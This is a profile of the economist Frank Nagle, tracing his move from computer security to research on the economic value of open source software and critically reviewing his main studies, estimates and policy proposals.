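# Frank Nagle, economist of open source: career, research and views on AI

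## Who is Frank Nagle, and how did he come to study open source?

Frank Nagle is an economist who studies what free software is worth and why companies help to write it. He left Harvard Business School in 2025 and is now a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chief economist of the Linux Foundation. The foundation is a non-profit, funded largely by member companies, that hosts the Linux operating system and many other software projects. His curriculum vitae also lists a visiting lectureship at Harvard's engineering school (Nagle, 2025), which is why recent profiles still call him a Harvard lecturer.

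Open source software is software whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone may read, use, change and pass on, usually at no charge. Linux and the Firefox browser are examples. Companies often build products on such code, and some write parts of it and give them away. Open source is hard to value. "Economists measure everything based on price and quantity," Nagle told George Washington University's open source office in a December 2025 interview (GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle*, 2025). The price of open source is generally zero, and nobody knows the quantity, because free copies leave no sales records.

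National accounts follow the same rule. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts final goods and services at the price buyers paid, so a product contributes its price times the quantity sold. If 1,000 companies each buy a $500 licence for a program that runs their websites, statisticians can record $500,000 of investment in software. If all 1,000 then switch to a free program that works equally well, that figure drops to zero, even though their websites run as before. Anyone who wants to value the free program has to find out how many copies are in use without sales records, and then choose a price for them, because multiplying by the actual price would still give zero.

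### Security work and the market for flaws

Nagle came to this problem from computer security. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Georgetown University in 2004, with minors in music and in science and technology in international affairs. A year before graduating, he started as a security analyst at iDefense, a Virginia company that sold intelligence about software flaws. He stayed until September 2007, by which time VeriSign owned the company and he was assistant director of vulnerability intelligence. His second post there was based in both London and Virginia. In London he took a master's degree in international business economics at City University, the first economics degree on his record, with a thesis on technology companies' IPOs before, during and after the dot-com bubble.

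Nagle was writing about the economics of computer security while he still worked in security. He and Michael Sutton, the director of iDefense's research laboratory, wrote a paper for the fifth Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, held at Cambridge University in June 2006. In a column written at the workshop, the security writer Schneier (2006) called the idea that economics has anything to do with computer security "relatively new" and dated it to work that he and Ross Anderson had done separately around 2001. Nagle's paper therefore belongs to the early years of research on the subject.

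In *Emerging Economic Models for Vulnerability Research*, Sutton and Nagle asked who pays for the discovery of vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break into a program) and how each way of paying affects software makers, their customers and the people who find the flaws. Earlier papers had worked from theoretical models, but Sutton and Nagle wanted to describe the existing trade. They divided it into five markets: governments, legitimate companies on the open market, the criminal underground, auctions (which barely existed yet) and the software makers themselves. They set out the costs, revenues and difficulties of each.

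One of the cases was their employer, iDefense, which bought information about software flaws from outside researchers and reported the flaws to the software's maker. Until the maker issued a repair, iDefense sold early warning by subscription, mostly to large financial institutions and government agencies. Every quarter it shared a $30,000 pool among the past year's five best contributors, and it had just offered $10,000 for any flaw in a Microsoft product that Microsoft rated "critical". Its one established rival in this practice, TippingPoint, used the information to build protection into its own security product instead of selling it directly. Some smaller companies paid their own staff to look for flaws and never told the software's maker about them because, Sutton and Nagle explained, a repair makes the information less valuable.

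The two men worked in the business they were describing, which several software makers were attacking at the time, and they presented their position as a source of insight. Their point about secrecy doesn't depend on that position. A report of a software flaw, like a program, costs almost nothing to copy, and its owner can sell it only while able to keep others from having it. The owners of open source software have deliberately given up that power.

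After iDefense, Nagle moved into consulting. He spent a year in Deloitte & Touche's federal security and privacy practice in Washington, then worked from October 2008 to May 2011 as a senior consultant at Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins. In those years he also taught at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), first a class on wireless security and then, in 2009 and 2010, a course on network investigation that he had developed. According to his staff profile, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Frank Nagle*, the course runs for two weeks and every FBI cyber agent has to pass it before going into the field. While working, he also studied for a master's degree in computer science at Georgetown, completing it in January 2011 with a thesis on quantifying privacy breaches in social networks.

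Nagle dates his interest in open source to this part of his life. As the interviewers at GW OSPO retell it, he was watching open source become a standard part of corporate technology when an executive approved the release of some internal tools as open source, with no economic analysis to support the decision. The interviewers name neither the company nor the year. The story was at least fourteen years old when they told it, and it probably makes his turn to open source look more sudden than it was, since he had been writing about odd markets for information since 2006. But it does illustrate the problem he went on to study, because the executive had no accepted way to compare what the tools had cost to write with what giving them away might bring back.

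### The doctorate and the "digital commons"

By the end of 2011, Nagle was a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. In May 2015 he received a Doctor of Business Administration in technology and operations management, so his training is more that of a business school than of an economics department. This shows in his later work, where he repeatedly examines whether a practice benefits the company that adopts it.

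The main title of Nagle's dissertation, *The Digital Commons: Tragedy or Opportunity?*, refers to the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in a 1968 article in *Science*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herder keeps the whole gain from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Software doesn't run out this way, because copying a program leaves just as much for the next person. The danger is that too little software will be written and maintained, because when anyone can take the code, each user has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

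Nagle studied how "crowdsourced" digital goods, which many scattered contributors build together, affect innovation and growth. He applied a version of this question to individual companies in *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity*, which he presented at seminars from Milan to Los Angeles. He reused his dissertation's main title for an essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Hardin's article. According to the summary in HBS Working Knowledge's *The Digital Commons* (2019), he contrasted Hardin's finite goods with digital ones and called for government policies that would support the benefits of the digital commons while limiting its drawbacks.

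The five professors on his committee had expertise in most of what he needed to study open source. Shane Greenstein and Marco Iansiti chaired it jointly. Greenstein, an economist of the internet, had studied its effect on local wages and the public research that produced it. Iansiti worked on technology strategy and the networks of partner companies that grow up around a product. Carliss Baldwin studied modularity, the division of a complicated design into parts that separate teams can work on without constant consultation. Large open source projects depend on modularity to function. Karim Lakhani had studied open source communities directly, including why users answer one another's technical questions for free. Feng Zhu studied competition between platforms, products such as operating systems and game consoles that gain value as outsiders build for them.

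### Putting a value on Apache

Nagle wrote his first journal article in economics with Greenstein, then at Northwestern University. They submitted it in September 2012, sixteen months after Nagle left Mandiant. *Digital dark matter and the economic contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2014) examines how much of a single free program's value the official statistics miss.

Apache is a web server, a program that sends pages to people's browsers. It descends from a server that programmers wrote at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois that also produced Mosaic, an early web browser. The university licensed Mosaic for millions of dollars, but the server's code was open to anyone, and people who ran websites added improvements as they needed them. When the lead programmer, Robert McCool, left for the browser company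 Netscape in 1994, these users lost their coordinator, and by early 1995 eight versions were in wide use. The eight teams merged their work and called the result Apache, ostensibly because it was "a patchy web server". By September 2013 it ran 57% of the million busiest websites, against 15% for the next most used server, nginx.

Greenstein and Nagle distinguished two errors that a free program like Apache introduces into the accounts. First, statisticians leave Apache out of the country's stock of software because it has no price, although companies use it just as they use software they have paid for. Second, economists misattribute what Apache contributes to a company's output. The figures include the company's sales through its website, the computers it bought and the staff it hired to run Apache, but not Apache itself. An economist who tries to explain the company's output from its recorded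 inputs will therefore credit Apache's share to the computers, the staff, or a general rise in productivity with no visible cause.

To find out whether the omission was large, the researchers needed the two missing numbers. Private companies owned the best data on servers and guarded it closely, so the researchers used non-proprietary information to build their own dataset, a 1% sample of all the "outward-facing" web servers in the United States, meaning those reachable from the public internet. Multiplying the number of Apache servers in the sample by 100 gives an estimate of the national total.

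To set a price, they relied on the economist William Nordhaus's principles for valuing goods that are never sold in a market. Nordhaus wrote of "near-market" goods, which have no price of their own but closely resemble things people buy. Apache fits well enough, because companies could buy commercial server software that did the same work, the best known of which Microsoft sold as part of its Windows server system. The value of the missing stock is then the number of Apache servers times the price of a comparable commercial product.

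The estimate was between $2 billion and $12 billion, or 1.3% to 8.7% of the prepackaged software recorded in the accounts as private investment in the United States. Those percentages imply a total stock of roughly $140 billion. Even the low estimate is a large omission for one program.

The sixfold range probably comes mostly from the price assumed for each server, since a 1% sample should give a fairly close count. Commercial server software was sold in cheap and expensive editions, and nobody can observe which one an Apache user would have bought. Greenstein and Nagle argued that the true figure was towards the upper end. It supports their view that Apache was especially common on sites with heavy traffic, whose owners would presumably have needed the more expensive products, and that the sample could not include servers on companies' internal networks. But some people who used Apache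 for free would have run fewer servers, or none, if each had cost several hundred dollars. Multiplying every free copy by a commercial price assumes that they would have paid for all of them. Any estimate of this type has the same problem, including the far larger figure of $8.8 trillion that Nagle and two colleagues later put on open source as a whole.

No one had estimated the public's return on the federally funded research that led to the internet. Greenstein and Nagle compared the cost of that research with their estimate of Apache's value alone and found a rate of return between 10.5% and 19%. They regarded this as an underestimate because it included the full cost of the research but left out everything else the internet made possible.

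The name "digital dark matter" comes from astronomy. Astronomers infer the existence of unseen matter from how fast galaxies rotate. Greenstein and Nagle borrowed the term for digital goods that have no price and no practical limit on copying, but that businesses use to produce other things. A slide presentation, *Digital Dark matter*, defines these goods in much the same way and adds that, at a price of zero, such a good "contributes nothing to GDP". Nagle was still using the comparison in a 2026 keynote, which Open edX's *Collaborate on the Core, Compete on the Edges* (2026) summarises. He likened open source to matter that astronomers know only by its effects on the things around it.

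Greenstein continued the server research with two other economists, Murciano-Goroff and Zhuo. In a 2021 paper, they reported that the size of the error depends on an organisation's age, location, industry and size, and that it grows as server software improves and new products enter. A single correction for the whole economy would therefore be too large for some kinds of organisation and too small for others. Nagle was not an author of the paper, but he supplied data from his own study, which had examined the question in individual companies rather than in the national accounts.

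## What has he found about the value of open source to companies and economies?

After his doctorate in 2015, Nagle joined the Marshall School of Business at the University of Southern California (USC) as an assistant professor of management and organization. In 2018 he went back to Harvard Business School, where he was an assistant professor in the Strategy unit until 2025. At USC he finished two studies of individual companies. His study of a French government policy and the $8.8 trillion estimate came out after he returned to Harvard.

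### Which companies gain from using free software

In the first company study, Nagle asked whether a company that uses more free software gets more out of the same staff and equipment. Economists who study the return on computers usually fit a production function, a formula that relates a company's output to its inputs. Nagle took a standard one and added a term for free open source software. In his July 2016 draft it reads:

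ln(value added) = α ln(other capital) + β ln(other labour) + γ₁ ln(IT capital) + γ₂ ln(IT labour) + γ₃ ln(free open source software) + error

Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it paid for materials and services. Because the terms are logarithms, γ₃ is the percentage by which value added rises when a company uses 1% more free open source software. Nagle counted paid versions separately, such as the Linux that Red Hat sells with support, because their price already appears in the accounts.

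His data came from Harte Hanks, a company that surveyed IT managers at thousands of business sites between 2000 and 2009. He also needed financial accounts, which limited him to 1,566 companies listed on the stock market. The managers had reported which operating systems their site used, but not how many machines ran each one, so Nagle estimated those numbers from market shares. Suppose a site had 100 PCs and reported one closed operating system, one free open source system and one paid open source system. If those three types held 90%, 7% and 3% of the market that year, he counted seven PCs as running free software. A "1% increase in use" is therefore a change in his estimate, which excludes free software other than operating systems.

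Companies that adopt Linux might be more productive simply because they are better run. Nagle tried to account for this in several ways. He gave more weight to adopters that had looked unlikely to adopt, and to non-adopters that had looked likely to, so that the two groups resembled each other. He compared companies with themselves in other years. He also used an instrumental variable, something that should affect a company's productivity only by changing how much free software it uses. He chose the amount of free software at other companies in the same counties, because a local supply of Linux specialists makes Linux easier to adopt. But a county with many Linux specialists probably also has many other good programmers, who could make a company more productive without using Linux. For some of the companies he also had survey scores for management quality, which showed no correlation with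 the use of free software.

Nagle's estimate of the gain from free software fell by at least 90% between his 2016 draft and the published paper, *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (2019). In the draft, he estimated that 1% more free software raised value added by 0.093%, or $2.2 million for the average company in his sample. In the published paper, he put the gain at between 0.002% and 0.008%, and found it only at companies with "an ecosystem of complementary capabilities". For the draft's average company, with value added of $2.37 billion, that is between $47,000 and $190,000. The news site ITWeb reported about $100,000, which is within that range. Such a large drop means that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method, so the estimate is too unreliable to use for budgeting.

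Nagle later wrote that roughly a quarter of the companies benefited, while the effect on the rest was indistinguishable from zero. He explained in *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, that companies that produced information technology or used a lot of it became more productive straight away. Others saw no increase in the year of adoption and only small ones later. Smaller companies gained more than large ones. This makes sense because, in the research Nagle reviewed for his draft, the purchase price was less than 10% of the total cost of using a program, and most of the money went on hardware and staff. A company that has to hire its first Linux administrator saves little by getting Linux for free.

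### Paying staff to give code away

Some companies go further and pay their programmers to improve software that competitors can use for free. Nagle's explanation in *Learning by Contributing* (2018) is that the programmers learn from the work. More experienced users comment on the code they submit, and the programmers return to their own company's systems understanding the software better.

To test this, he took a subset of the companies from the productivity study and added Linux Foundation records of which companies had contributed code to Linux. He compared contributors with "free riders", companies that used open source without contributing to it, by matching (pairing each contributor with a similar company) and by using data on the same companies over several years. The contributors got up to 100% more productive value from the software they used.

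That figure is a maximum, and it doubles a gain that was small to begin with. Better programmers could also explain the gain, since companies choose whether to contribute, and the ones that can spare good programmers for Linux may simply have better ones. Matching can only even out differences that appear in the data. But one result favours learning as the explanation. Nagle reported in MIT Sloan Management Review that the benefit came mainly from writing code and much less from approving other people's code. Approval is a job for senior contributors, who have less left to learn. If contributing were merely a sign of a strong company, the companies that employed those senior people should have gained at least as much.

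The evidence covers only one project, Linux. Changelog's *Learn by contributing* notes that the study focused on large organisations and that Nagle planned further research. Productivity also isn't the same as profit, and a later paper by other researchers, *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development*, still treats the effect of open source development on profit as an open question. Publicity for Nagle's talks has been less careful. According to FINOS's *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a summary of his October talk to people from the finance industry, even small contributions can double the productivity benefit. The 2018 study gives little support for "small", since companies that contributed more also gained more.

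### France's 2012 guidelines

A government that pays for open source faces the same difficulty as a company, because foreigners can use the result too. Nagle studied this problem in France. In September 2012 the prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed Circulaire 5608, guidelines under which government departments were to consider open source software whenever they bought new technology or made major changes to old systems. The guidelines were meant to save money. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019), he examined whether they also led people in France to write more open source software, and whether France benefited as a result.

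He measured contributions on GitHub, the website where most open source projects keep their code. About half of GitHub's users give their location, and his main dataset held 62 million commits (saved changes to a project) from 22 European countries between January 2009 and September 2016. He took the change in France after the guidelines and subtracted the change in the other countries over the same period, a method called "difference in differences". He found at least 49,659 extra commits a month in France. About 400 more people contributed on an average day than would have otherwise, and between 67 and 245 more people a month contributed for the first time. Commits rose at about the same rate inside and outside working hours, so both hobbyists and paid staff were probably writing more.

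GitHub was growing quickly everywhere in those years. Even if all countries grow at the same rate, a large one will pull away from smaller ones in the raw number of commits, and in the basic comparison that could look like an effect of the policy. Nagle's second method deals with much of this problem by comparing France with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that had followed France closely before the guidelines. In that earlier period, the real France averaged 20,656 commits a month and the synthetic one 20,659. Afterwards the real France was ahead in most months, and the gap widened.

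He also had an unusually good check in Italy, which had passed a very similar law in August 2012 and then ignored it. If some wider trend had produced both the laws and the extra code, Italian contributions should have risen too, but Nagle found no significant increase. That result makes a shared European cause unlikely, though it can't rule out one specific to France.

To put a price on the extra code, Nagle used COCOMO II, a standard model that estimates programming work from the length of a program. With its default settings the formula is:

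person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.0997

The exponent is slightly above one, so doubling the length of a program more than doubles the work. Nagle assumed that each commit contained a single line, which gave him about 215 person-months of work for each month of extra commits. At the median American programmer's salary of $7,735 a month, this comes to $1.66 million a month, or nearly $20 million a year. He considered this a lower bound because many commits are longer than one line.

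His claims about the benefits to France itself are much weaker. Nagle reported yearly increases of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points in the share of business sites using open source, 9% to 18% in the number of new IT companies, and 6.6% to 14% in IT jobs, along with a 5% to 16% fall in applications for software patents. But when he compared France directly with the other countries, the effect on companies' use of open source was negative and not statistically significant. He got the reported increase in use by estimating how much use rises with contributions and multiplying that by the extra French contributions.

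The direct comparison did show more IT jobs in France, but the size of the effect Nagle attributed to open source is hard to believe. He linked between 42,384 and 90,066 extra jobs a year to 883 new GitHub contributors, or between 48 and 102 jobs for each contributor. He addressed this in the paper, noting that GitHub captures only some of the new contributors while the job figures cover the whole country. He also gave the example of Frédéric Bardeau, a communications consultant who opened a GitHub account six months after the guidelines and a month later founded Simplon.co, which teaches programming to disadvantaged people. Bardeau's career shows that such a chain of events is possible, but anything else that helped French technology companies after 2012 would also show up in these numbers as an effect of the guidelines. Nagle ran his Italian check only on the commits.

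By September 2025, according to his curriculum vitae, Nagle had retitled the paper *Inducing Firms to Contribute to Crowdsourced Public Goods*, and it was in a second round of revision at the journal *Organization Science*. The new title mentions only contributions, where the evidence is strongest. He studied new companies separately with Nataliya Langburd Wright and Greenstein in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (2023). They compared countries and found that more activity on GitHub was followed by more new technology companies the next year.

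### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Nagle's best-known study is *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper he released in January 2024 with Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou. Hoffmann, who has a doctorate in economics from Texas A&M University, was then a postdoctoral fellow at the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH), a research group with which Nagle was affiliated. Zhou was a doctoral student. The Linux Foundation, which later employed Nagle, sponsored the research.

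The researchers began with two datasets showing which open source packages (reusable pieces of software) companies use. According to The Decoder, one was a census of the open source code inside companies' products, and the other came from BuiltWith, a service that identifies the software behind public websites. From these, they compiled a list of widely used packages and estimated how many companies used each one at the end of 2020.

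Next they worked out what it would cost to write each package again. They counted its lines of code, used the COCOMO II model to convert the lines into working time, and multiplied the time by programmers' wages, allowing for differences between countries. The total for all the packages was $4.15 billion, which is the supply-side value, or the cost of writing the existing software again once.

For the demand-side value, the researchers multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it. If 5,000 companies use a package that costs $1 million to write, it adds $1 million to the supply side and $5 billion to the demand side. The demand-side total was $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times the supply-side figure. They also gave ranges of $1.22 billion to $6.22 billion for the supply side and $2.59 trillion to $13.18 trillion for the demand side. In both ranges, the top is about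 five times the bottom because the two ends use different wages.

A small part of the code accounts for much of the value. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, code in the programming language Go makes up more than $5 trillion of the demand-side value, over half of the total, but would cost $803 million to write again. Python, the second most popular language on GitHub, has a supply-side value of $55 million. The economist Irina Telyukova, a former professor who discussed the paper on Aker and Mull's podcast episode *The Value of Software with Irina Telyukova*, was surprised by the Python figure and suspected that the data might not be fully representative. About 5% of the developers wrote the code that makes up 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value.

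The paper's other main finding is that companies "would need to spend 3.5 times more on software" if open source did not exist. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times actual spending. "3.5 times more" therefore means 3.5 times the present total, and the increase is about 2.6 times what companies spend now. The sum also combines a single year's spending (the $3.4 trillion) with a one-off cost of writing software that companies could then use for years (the $8.8 trillion).

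### Would companies rebuild it or buy it?

The most serious objection came from Chad Whitacre, who ran the open source programme at the software company Sentry. In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, published nine days after the paper's release, Whitacre (2024) accepted the supply-side figure but rejected the multiplication. He argued that if open source vanished, somebody would write each program once and sell it to other companies, so they would not each have to write their own. His example was curl, a small program for transferring data that tens of thousands of companies use. The paper assumes that every one of them would write it from scratch. Telyukova made the same point on the podcast, although she thought the paper did a good job of a difficult task.

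The three researchers had considered this case in an appendix, where they imagined one company rebuilding each package and charging for it. Whitacre gives their result as $177 million, about 1/50,000 of $8.8 trillion. On that figure, companies would spend 0.005% more than they do now.

Whitacre is right that companies would mostly buy, but $177 million must be too low. Companies that rewrote the software to sell it would have to recover what they spent, and the paper's estimate of that cost is $4.15 billion. Greenstein and Nagle had valued Apache alone at $2 billion or more in the United States, at commercial prices. No company would pay more for a program than it would cost to write its own, so $8.8 trillion is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. The true cost of losing open source is probably between $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion, depending on how much sellers could charge. In a discussion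 that members of the Sustain forum shared, one person expected software prices to be much higher if companies could only buy, and thought companies would also spend more on training staff to use each seller's product.

Whitacre emailed his objection to the researchers and posted the message on the same forum. In the appendix, they had already explained that they preferred the rebuilding method because, for lack of data, a market-price estimate would need "complexities and assumptions". Whitacre found this unconvincing because the rebuilding method also needs a large assumption. The researchers had not replied in the thread by its last post, in February 2024. Nagle was still using a figure of nearly $9 trillion in his October 2025 talk.

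Luis Villa of Tidelift, a company that works with open source maintainers, thought the total was too low. In *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars* (Villa, 2024), he pointed out that the researchers had excluded operating systems and apparently web browsers too, which are among the most complex and widely used programs. An older estimate put the cost of rewriting Debian, a version of Linux with its accompanying software, at between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2000. Including operating systems would raise the supply-side value. It would raise the demand-side value even more, but only by assuming that every company would write its own operating system, which strengthens Whitacre's objection.

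Villa also mentioned a study for the European Commission, which estimated that open source adds between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European Union's GDP each year. Nagle served on the study's board of experts. This figure is far smaller than $8.8 trillion, but the two don't contradict each other, since one is a yearly addition to output in Europe and the other is the cost of rebuilding a worldwide stock of software thousands of times over.

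In September 2025 Nagle's curriculum vitae still listed *The Value of Open Source Software* as a working paper. It marked several other papers on the same list as under review or in revision at a journal, but not this one.

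## What has he done with Harvard's innovation laboratory and the Linux Foundation, and where does he work now?

When Nagle returned to Harvard in 2018, he began working with the Linux Foundation to find out which free programs companies depend on most and whether anyone is maintaining them. He did this through the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH), a university-wide research group that takes on practical problems from partners such as NASA and Harvard Medical School and studies how people solve them. Nagle was a faculty affiliate there until 2025. He worked with Karim Lakhani, who had served on his doctoral committee and who shared the foundation's grants with him.

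On the foundation's side, the work was part of the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the foundation started in 2014 after the discovery of a security flaw called Heartbleed. A programmer had mistakenly introduced the flaw in 2012 into OpenSSL, a free program that websites use to encrypt their traffic. It affected nearly 20% of secure websites and went unnoticed for two years. In *Why Congress should invest in open-source software*, an October 2020 Brookings article, Nagle blamed this partly on OpenSSL having one full-time engineer and a few part-time volunteers. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and other companies gave millions of dollars through the Initiative to support OpenSSL and other critical projects.

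Nagle's CV lists him as co-director of the "HBS/Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative" from 2018 to 2025. But in the acknowledgements of Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート(2020年度版)*, the Japanese edition of a survey report, he thanked Lakhani and Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, as the Initiative's co-directors. Nagle's title probably refers to Harvard's joint research with the foundation, not to the fund that paid for work on OpenSSL. By the end of 2020 the Initiative had become part of the Open Source Security Foundation, a larger group that the Linux Foundation also hosts.

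### Which packages are inside companies' products

The Initiative had learned about OpenSSL's troubles from a disaster. To find the next troubled project before another disaster, Nagle and his colleagues set out to count the open source packages that companies build into their products. They called the study Census II because an earlier census had covered packages in Debian Linux. They published preliminary results in 2020 and the full study in March 2022. Census III followed in December 2024.

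Companies rarely publish what is inside their products, but many hire software composition analysis firms to scan their code and list the open source packages in it. The companies can then check those packages for known flaws and licence problems. Three of these firms, Snyk, Synopsys and FOSSA, supplied the data for Census II.

Ranking the packages is hard because packages depend on other packages. A company's programmers may choose one package and get a second only because the first depends on it. They may never have heard of the second, but a flaw in it can still let an attacker in. JavaScript programmers also distort the count by splitting their work into many small packages, which they share through a service called npm. Census II therefore has eight lists of 500 packages each. The lists separate npm from everything else, direct use from direct and indirect use combined, and single versions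 of a package from all its versions together. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation (2022) counted more than one thousand widely used packages across the study.

In one of the Census II datasets, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages, or fewer than three developers per package. Other people may help without adding lines, by reviewing changes or answering bug reports, but a package with two main authors is still in trouble if both lose interest. In his 2020 article, Nagle had already described other weaknesses that the preliminary results revealed. Companies relied on packages that were out of date or not regularly maintained. Package names followed no common convention, so a company could struggle to tell which of its software needed updating. Some projects also had too few safeguards against contributors inserting backdoors.

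Scanning firms look inside applications, so the census misses some system packages, which often sit outside them. David Wheeler, the foundation's director of open source supply chain security and one of the study's four authors, warned of this gap in *Now available* (Wheeler, 2024), which announced Census III. OpenSSL usually comes with the operating system, so the census is weakest on the kind of software that led to the Initiative. The lists were still useful, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited Census II as a step towards deciding which software to fix first in its account of a US House hearing on open source security.

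### Why contributors write code, and how little time goes to security

In 2020, Nagle and Wheeler also surveyed open source contributors with Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, then at New York University, and two LISH researchers. They wrote to contributors to the most widely used projects in the preliminary census and invited everyone else through an open call. Nagle and Wheeler promoted the survey on the podcast CHAOSScast that July. According to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020), 1,866 people responded. The researchers counted 1,196 of the responses, of which only about 600 were complete.

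About three quarters of the respondents had full-time jobs, and just over half were paid specifically for open source work. Yet the three most common motives for contributing were needing a feature or fix, enjoying learning, and wanting creative work, none of which involved money (Linux Foundation, 2020). The share of respondents who could contribute without asking their employers' permission was 45%, up from 36% ten years earlier.

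The result that drew the most attention was that respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security, and the share they wanted to spend was only 0.06% higher. The researchers concluded that asking volunteers to care more would not work and that someone else would have to do the security work or pay for it.

A reader could not reproduce the 2.27% from the survey data. In *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), a post on Philippe Cloutier's website, the reader complained that the report didn't explain the calculation and that the foundation had not answered a question about it after three weeks. The report, as quoted in the post, refers to time spent "responding to security issues", which the foundation's announcement shortened to time spent "on security". A programmer who tests code carefully before releasing it makes the software safer without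 responding to any issue. So the survey is good evidence that few contributors want to do more security work, but weaker evidence of how much they already do.

### What organisations contribute

The third project surveyed organisations on how much they put into open source. Sam Boysel, a postdoctoral researcher whom Nagle advised at Harvard, led it with co-authors from GitHub, the Linux Foundation and several universities. The survey received 501 responses, 159 of them with enough information to use (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024, *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*). Those 159 organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' working time.

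To value that time, the researchers used a simple formula:

annual value = number of employees working on open source × share of their time spent on it × 1,920 hours × $45

The median organisation gave $345,600 of labour by this measure, equivalent to four people working full-time. The largest gave $622 million, or 43% of all the labour in the survey, equivalent to 7,200 full-time workers at $86,400 each. The total also depends heavily on which survey question is used. When the researchers used only the 47 organisations that had reported their hours directly, it fell from $1.45 billion to $9.1 million. Much of the gap may come from large organisations that didn't know their hours, but the $1.7 billion figure still depends on respondents' guesses about how their colleagues spend the week.

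Boysel and colleagues then estimated the worldwide total. On GitHub they found 21,399 organisations whose employees had made at least five commits in a year. Multiplying the survey's average contribution by that number would give more than $225 billion, about as much as all software developers in the United States earn. Because the survey had attracted unusually generous organisations, they reweighted the responses to match the distribution of commits on GitHub, where most organisations contribute little. This lowered the estimate to $7.7 billion a year, with a range of $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion under other assumptions. The reweighting removes more than 95% of the simple total, so the estimate is informative only if the reweighting is nearly right, and that depends on commits being a fair guide to the dollar value of contributions.

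The survey is more reliable on where the support goes. Security audits made up 6% of the types of code contribution respondents reported, and bug reports made up 19%. Carter and Woodward (2024) found in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* that 57% of the direct payments respondents itemised went to contractors and 4% to individual maintainers. Many of the people the census identified as essential therefore probably receive little money directly from the organisations that use their work.

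### What he asked the US government to do

Nagle raised these problems with policymakers in a series of articles for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation. In the first, in October 2020, he asked Congress to use its next infrastructure bill to fund open source directly, favour it in purchasing rules, and give volunteers tax credits. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free package called log4j, was disclosed in December 2021, and attackers tried to exploit it more than 800,000 times in 72 hours. The White House called technology companies and open source groups to a meeting the next month. Nagle followed the meeting with another Brookings article, *How to prioritize the improvement of open-source software security*, published on 2 March 2022, the same day as Census II.

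Nagle (2022) set out his fullest policy programme in *Strengthening digital infrastructure*, a brief published that May. He argued that open source suffers from a market failure, because companies that can use it for free invest too little in it. Government policy didn't fill the gap, because it dealt almost entirely with the government's own software. For instance, a 2016 memorandum required agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom code as open source, but gave nothing to projects outside government.

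The brief contains eleven proposals, including a federal open source office, probably in the White House, to coordinate the others. Three would have the government measure who writes open source, who uses it, and what policies companies and governments have towards it. Nagle compared this with the maps of broadband coverage that officials use to decide where to build. Four are meant to increase the economic benefit of open source through research funding, training, tax credits and clearer regulation. The last three deal with security. Nagle wanted private companies to list the components of their software, as a 2021 executive order already required of the government's suppliers. He also wanted partnerships with industry and public money for the security of critical projects.

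Some of his proposals fit his findings better than others. The case for measurement is strong, because in his studies he repeatedly had to estimate how much free software was in use. But he suggested adding questions to a Census Bureau survey that goes out with the Annual Survey of Manufacturers, so the answers would miss most companies whose main business is software. The tax credit looks even weaker. He modelled it on a New York bill that offered $200 towards a contributor's expenses and had been introduced in every session since 2009 without leaving committee. His 2020 survey had found that people mostly contribute for reasons other than money, so $200 is unlikely to change how many do.

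Nagle also chose the more favourable numbers from his research. He told readers that public investment in Apache had earned "at least 17%", well above the 7% that the government commonly uses as a baseline. His published range with Greenstein starts at 10.5%, which is still above the baseline, so his conclusion stands. He also repeated his highest French figures for new IT companies and IT jobs, the weakest part of that study.

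### Present posts

Nagle was an assistant professor at Harvard Business School when the Linux Foundation (2025) announced his appointment as "Advising Chief Economist" on 20 May 2025. Later that year he left the school to become a research scientist at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research group in the university's business school, where he also teaches executives. He kept a link with Harvard as a visiting lecturer in its engineering school, teaching a course on business, strategy and entrepreneurship. His Harvard page listed all three posts in August 2026. He is "Chief Economist" of the foundation in his curriculum vitae, but the Harvard page and his MIT profile, as of September 2026, still included the word "Advising".

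At the foundation, Nagle leads research on the economic effects of open source, including open source AI, and develops ways to support start-ups that build on free software. He is also expected to argue for open source, and in the announcement he described his focus as "expanding the open source market position through partnerships, research and advocacy".

Part of his job is persuading companies that contributing to open source pays. At a 2026 conference for Open edX, a free platform for online courses, he estimated that replacing the platform would cost about $42 million. Open edX reported that he was also finishing a calculator to help organisations estimate the return on their own contributions. It would start from real data, which each organisation could replace with its own.

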